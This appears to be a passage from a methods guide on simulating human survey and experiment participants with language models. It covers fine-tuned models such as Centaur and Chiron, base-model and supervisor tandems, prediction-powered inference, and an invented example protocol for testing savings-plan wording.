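Training a model on what people did removes the need to describe the bias. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on the psychology experiments in Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues tested it on tasks from Psych-201 that were not in its training set. Its predictions improved by an average *d* of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10, so the true average gain probably lies between about 0.08 and 0.48. Post-training can therefore make a model more human-like when its target is human behaviour, even though it made predictions worse when its target was helpful or correct answers.

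One objection to Centaur is that it may not read new material closely, since it did no better on the reworded moral scenarios than the Llama model it came from. Hullman and colleagues object more broadly that success on a sample of experiments can't rule out systematic error on others, so it doesn't establish the claim by Centaur's creators that the model can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". Predicting a person's next response from their real earlier ones also differs from simulating a whole session, in which early mistakes can build up.

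Centaur's gain on unfamiliar tasks counts against the suspicion that it learned only its training experiments. It was also made to continue from its own earlier responses, and the resulting sessions were compared with human ones, which addresses the gap between predicting and simulating. Neither result resolves the problem of the reworded scenarios, because a model can improve on average and still fail to respond to a changed word. An average over many tasks also doesn't show that Centaur commits any particular bias at the human rate.

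Kolluri and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to social science. They assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and fine-tuned language models on the individual answers, which made simulated results more accurate across a range of fields. Their collection is closer to what pollsters and policy researchers study than Psych-101 is, which consists largely of laboratory tasks with many repeated trials.

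The most recent evidence comes from *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which introduces a model called Chiron. The paper compares Chiron with leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on 15 studies kept out of Chiron's training.

| Measure | Chiron | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in effect size (*d*) | 0.224 | 0.798 to 3.895 |
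| Correlation with human effect sizes | 0.873 | 0.540 to 0.703 |
| Effects in the right direction | 90.5% | 78.6% to 83.3% |
| Error in the distribution of answers | 0.0755 | 0.1248 to 0.1638 |
| Agreement on which effects are significant (F1) | 0.678 | 0.741 to 0.785 |

Training on data from people corrected most of the exaggeration that other simulations show. The last row shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because smaller, more realistic effects reach statistical significance less often. The average error of 0.224 is still larger than many effects that social scientists look for, so using Chiron to decide how many participants a study needs would be risky.

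*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) fine-tuned models on data from a small pilot of the same study and found that the simulated treatment effects copied whatever differences the pilot happened to contain. If 50 people who saw one message saved more than 50 who saw another by chance, a model trained on those 100 people will reproduce the difference in 10,000 simulated ones. The large sample makes the result look precise, but all the information about the effect still comes from the original 100. The models could rank participants to some extent, but they could not estimate the size of the effect, which the trial was meant to measure.

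### Pair a base model with a supervisor

Base models keep more human variety but drift off topic, while assistants stay on topic but sound like assistants. Kang and colleagues combine the two in what they call a tandem model, where a base model drafts several replies and an assistant chooses one. The assistant can't rewrite the replies, so every word the simulated person says comes from the base model.

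A planning conversation illustrates the problem. A user has ten private wishes for a day out, including outdoor seating, and the other speaker opens by asking how the user is. The real person and the base model both say they are fine, but the assistant immediately asks for places with outdoor seating. Assistants playing users mentioned between 2.8 and 6.6 of their wishes per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

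The tandem scored almost the same as base models on how closely a set of replies resembles human ones. Base models reached 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 means the replies are indistinguishable from human ones, and assistants scored much lower. The tandem also came closest to people in the order in which speakers ask, inform and confirm. These tests used five collections of English conversations and did not measure cognitive biases.

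How the supervisor chooses between replies matters a lot when simulating biases. Suppose a base model answers the bat-and-ball question correctly 29 percent of the time, the same rate as people, and drafts eight replies. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.71⁸, or about 94 percent, so a supervisor that prefers correct answers would turn a perfect simulation into a hyper-rational one. The supervisor should throw out only replies that make no sense in the conversation and pick at random from the rest.

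Kang and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, a supervisor that judges what the simulated person would know. If a draft uses a fact or method, the supervisor estimates the probability that someone with the simulated person's background knows it, and accepts the draft with that probability. Otherwise, the base model writes another draft with an instruction not to use that fact or method. This could help with knowledge leakage, since base models make many typical human errors but usually less often than people do.

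The two models' errors would multiply, though. If 29 percent of people can solve the puzzle and the base model already solves it 29 percent of the time, a supervisor that accepts correct answers with a probability of 0.29 would leave only about 8 percent of answers correct. If the base model solves it 60 percent of the time, the supervisor should accept about half of the correct answers. So the supervisor needs the base model's success rate as well as the person's. The person's rate would have to come from human data, because the exam experiments showed that language models are also bad at estimating what people find difficult.

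The same need for human data applies to other changes of procedure, such as the private notebook that helped simulated negotiators reach agreement.

### What human data allow a researcher to conclude

Hullman and colleagues separate two uses of human answers that researchers often confuse. In one, which they call heuristic validation, the researcher checks a simulation against people on some tasks, finds a good match, and then uses simulated answers alone on related tasks. However good the match, this can justify exploratory work, such as finding confusing questions or choosing which of many designs to try on people, but not a conclusion about how people behave.

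Small errors can bias a result when they vary with the factor under study. Suppose a simulation overstates how many people accept a bet by 5 points when the prompt describes gains, and understates it by 5 points when the prompt describes losses. The errors cancel in the overall average, but the framing effect is off by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly. Using its labels in a standard analysis still biased the result by about 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

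*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) measured how realistic the data were and how accurate the treatment effects were in the same simulations, and found that realism was a weak guide to accuracy. A simulation meant for estimating effects therefore has to pass a test of how accurately it estimates them.

The other use keeps the human answers in the final estimate and lets the model adjust them, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. The researcher surveys some people, has the model predict those same people's answers, and also has it predict answers for a much larger simulated sample from the same population. Then

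estimate = human average − λ × (model's average for the surveyed people − model's average for the larger sample).

Suppose 60 percent of 200 surveyed people accept a bet. The model predicts 30 percent for those 200 and 33 percent for 2,000 simulated people. With λ at 1, the estimate is 60 − (30 − 33), or 63 percent. The model is about 30 points too low in both samples, so the error cancels. The remaining 3-point difference suggests that the surveyed people were slightly less willing to bet than the population. In practice, the method uses the λ that gives the most precise estimate. If the model's predictions are uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the surveyed 60 percent.

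This correction allows a normal statistical conclusion, with a confidence interval, without assuming that the model is accurate. It requires that the surveyed and simulated people represent the same population, that the model was not trained on the surveyed people's answers, and that the human sample is reasonably large. It corrects an average or an effect but does not make the simulated individuals more faithful.

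The gain is usually small. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people, *n* the number surveyed and *N* the number simulated, the best λ makes the human sample worth

*n* / (1 − ρ² × *N*/(*n* + *N*))

people. With a very large simulated sample, a correlation of 0.2, about what the Columbia twins achieved, makes 100 people worth 104. A correlation of 0.5 makes them worth 133, and doubling the sample's value takes a correlation of 0.71. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated moral decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. In another, the gain was up to 14 percent. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* found that conventional statistical modelling of the same background questions gained just as much.

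To help decide whether to use the model at all, a researcher can also estimate its equivalent sample size. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines this as the number of human observations from the task that an ordinary algorithm must be trained on to predict as well as the model does. If that number is 75 and the researcher already has answers from 400 people, an ordinary algorithm trained on those answers will probably do better.

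### A protocol for one study

Suppose a pension provider has written 60 descriptions of the same savings plan and wants to find one that leads more people to accept the plan. The payments are the same in every description, so any difference in acceptance is a framing effect. Testing each description on 200 people would take 12,000 participants. The protocol below uses 4,800, and its results are invented.

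1. **Fix the plan.** The researcher writes down the decision, the smallest difference that matters (10 percentage points), the models and the prompts. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* explains why this matters: a simulation involves many small choices, and someone who tries enough of them can get almost any result. Here, the candidates are an assistant asked for percentages and the same assistant playing individual customers.

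2. **Run a human pilot.** The researcher picks 12 of the 60 descriptions at random and shows each to 200 of the provider's customers, 2,400 people in all. Four descriptions are for adjusting the prompts, and the other eight stay hidden until the test.

3. **Adjust once.** On the four descriptions, the forecasts put the best ones in the right order but make the differences between them twice as large as they are. The researcher halves the differences and changes nothing afterwards. If any description resembles a published experiment, this is also the time to run the test with named and invented material.

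4. **Test against a guess that uses no model.** The guess is that every hidden description will do as well as the average of the first four. Over the eight, it misses by 8 points on average, the forecasts by 5 and the role-play by 21. Even a perfect forecast would miss by about 3, because 200 people give an imprecise percentage.

5. **Apply the stopping rule.** The simulation continues only if it beats the guess on at least seven of the eight descriptions. If the two were equally good, that would happen by luck less than 4 percent of the time. The forecasts win on seven and continue, and the role-play fails.

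6. **Let people decide.** The forecasts rank the 48 untested descriptions. The top five, plus the best from the pilot, go to 400 new customers each. The provider chooses by those 2,400 answers and reports only the human percentages.

A hyper-rational simulation will find the guess in step 4 hard to beat. Because wording doesn't affect its predictions, it gives all 60 descriptions the same acceptance rate and can't identify the better ones. A caricature exaggerates the effect of wording, but step 3 can correct this if the simulation ranks the descriptions in the right order.

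If nothing passes step 5, the researcher stops simulating and spends the remaining budget on people. The researcher may not rewrite the prompt and test it again on the same eight descriptions, because the prompt would gradually come to fit those eight. A fair second attempt would need eight new descriptions and another 1,600 people, which is too expensive for a tool meant to save money. The researcher should also skip the simulation and study people if the decision depends on the exact size of an effect, or on a group too small to appear in the pilot in useful numbers.

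Prediction-powered inference could still make the final comparison more precise. At a correlation of 0.2, using it with the last 2,400 customers would give about the same precision as having 2,500, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than recruiting another hundred people.
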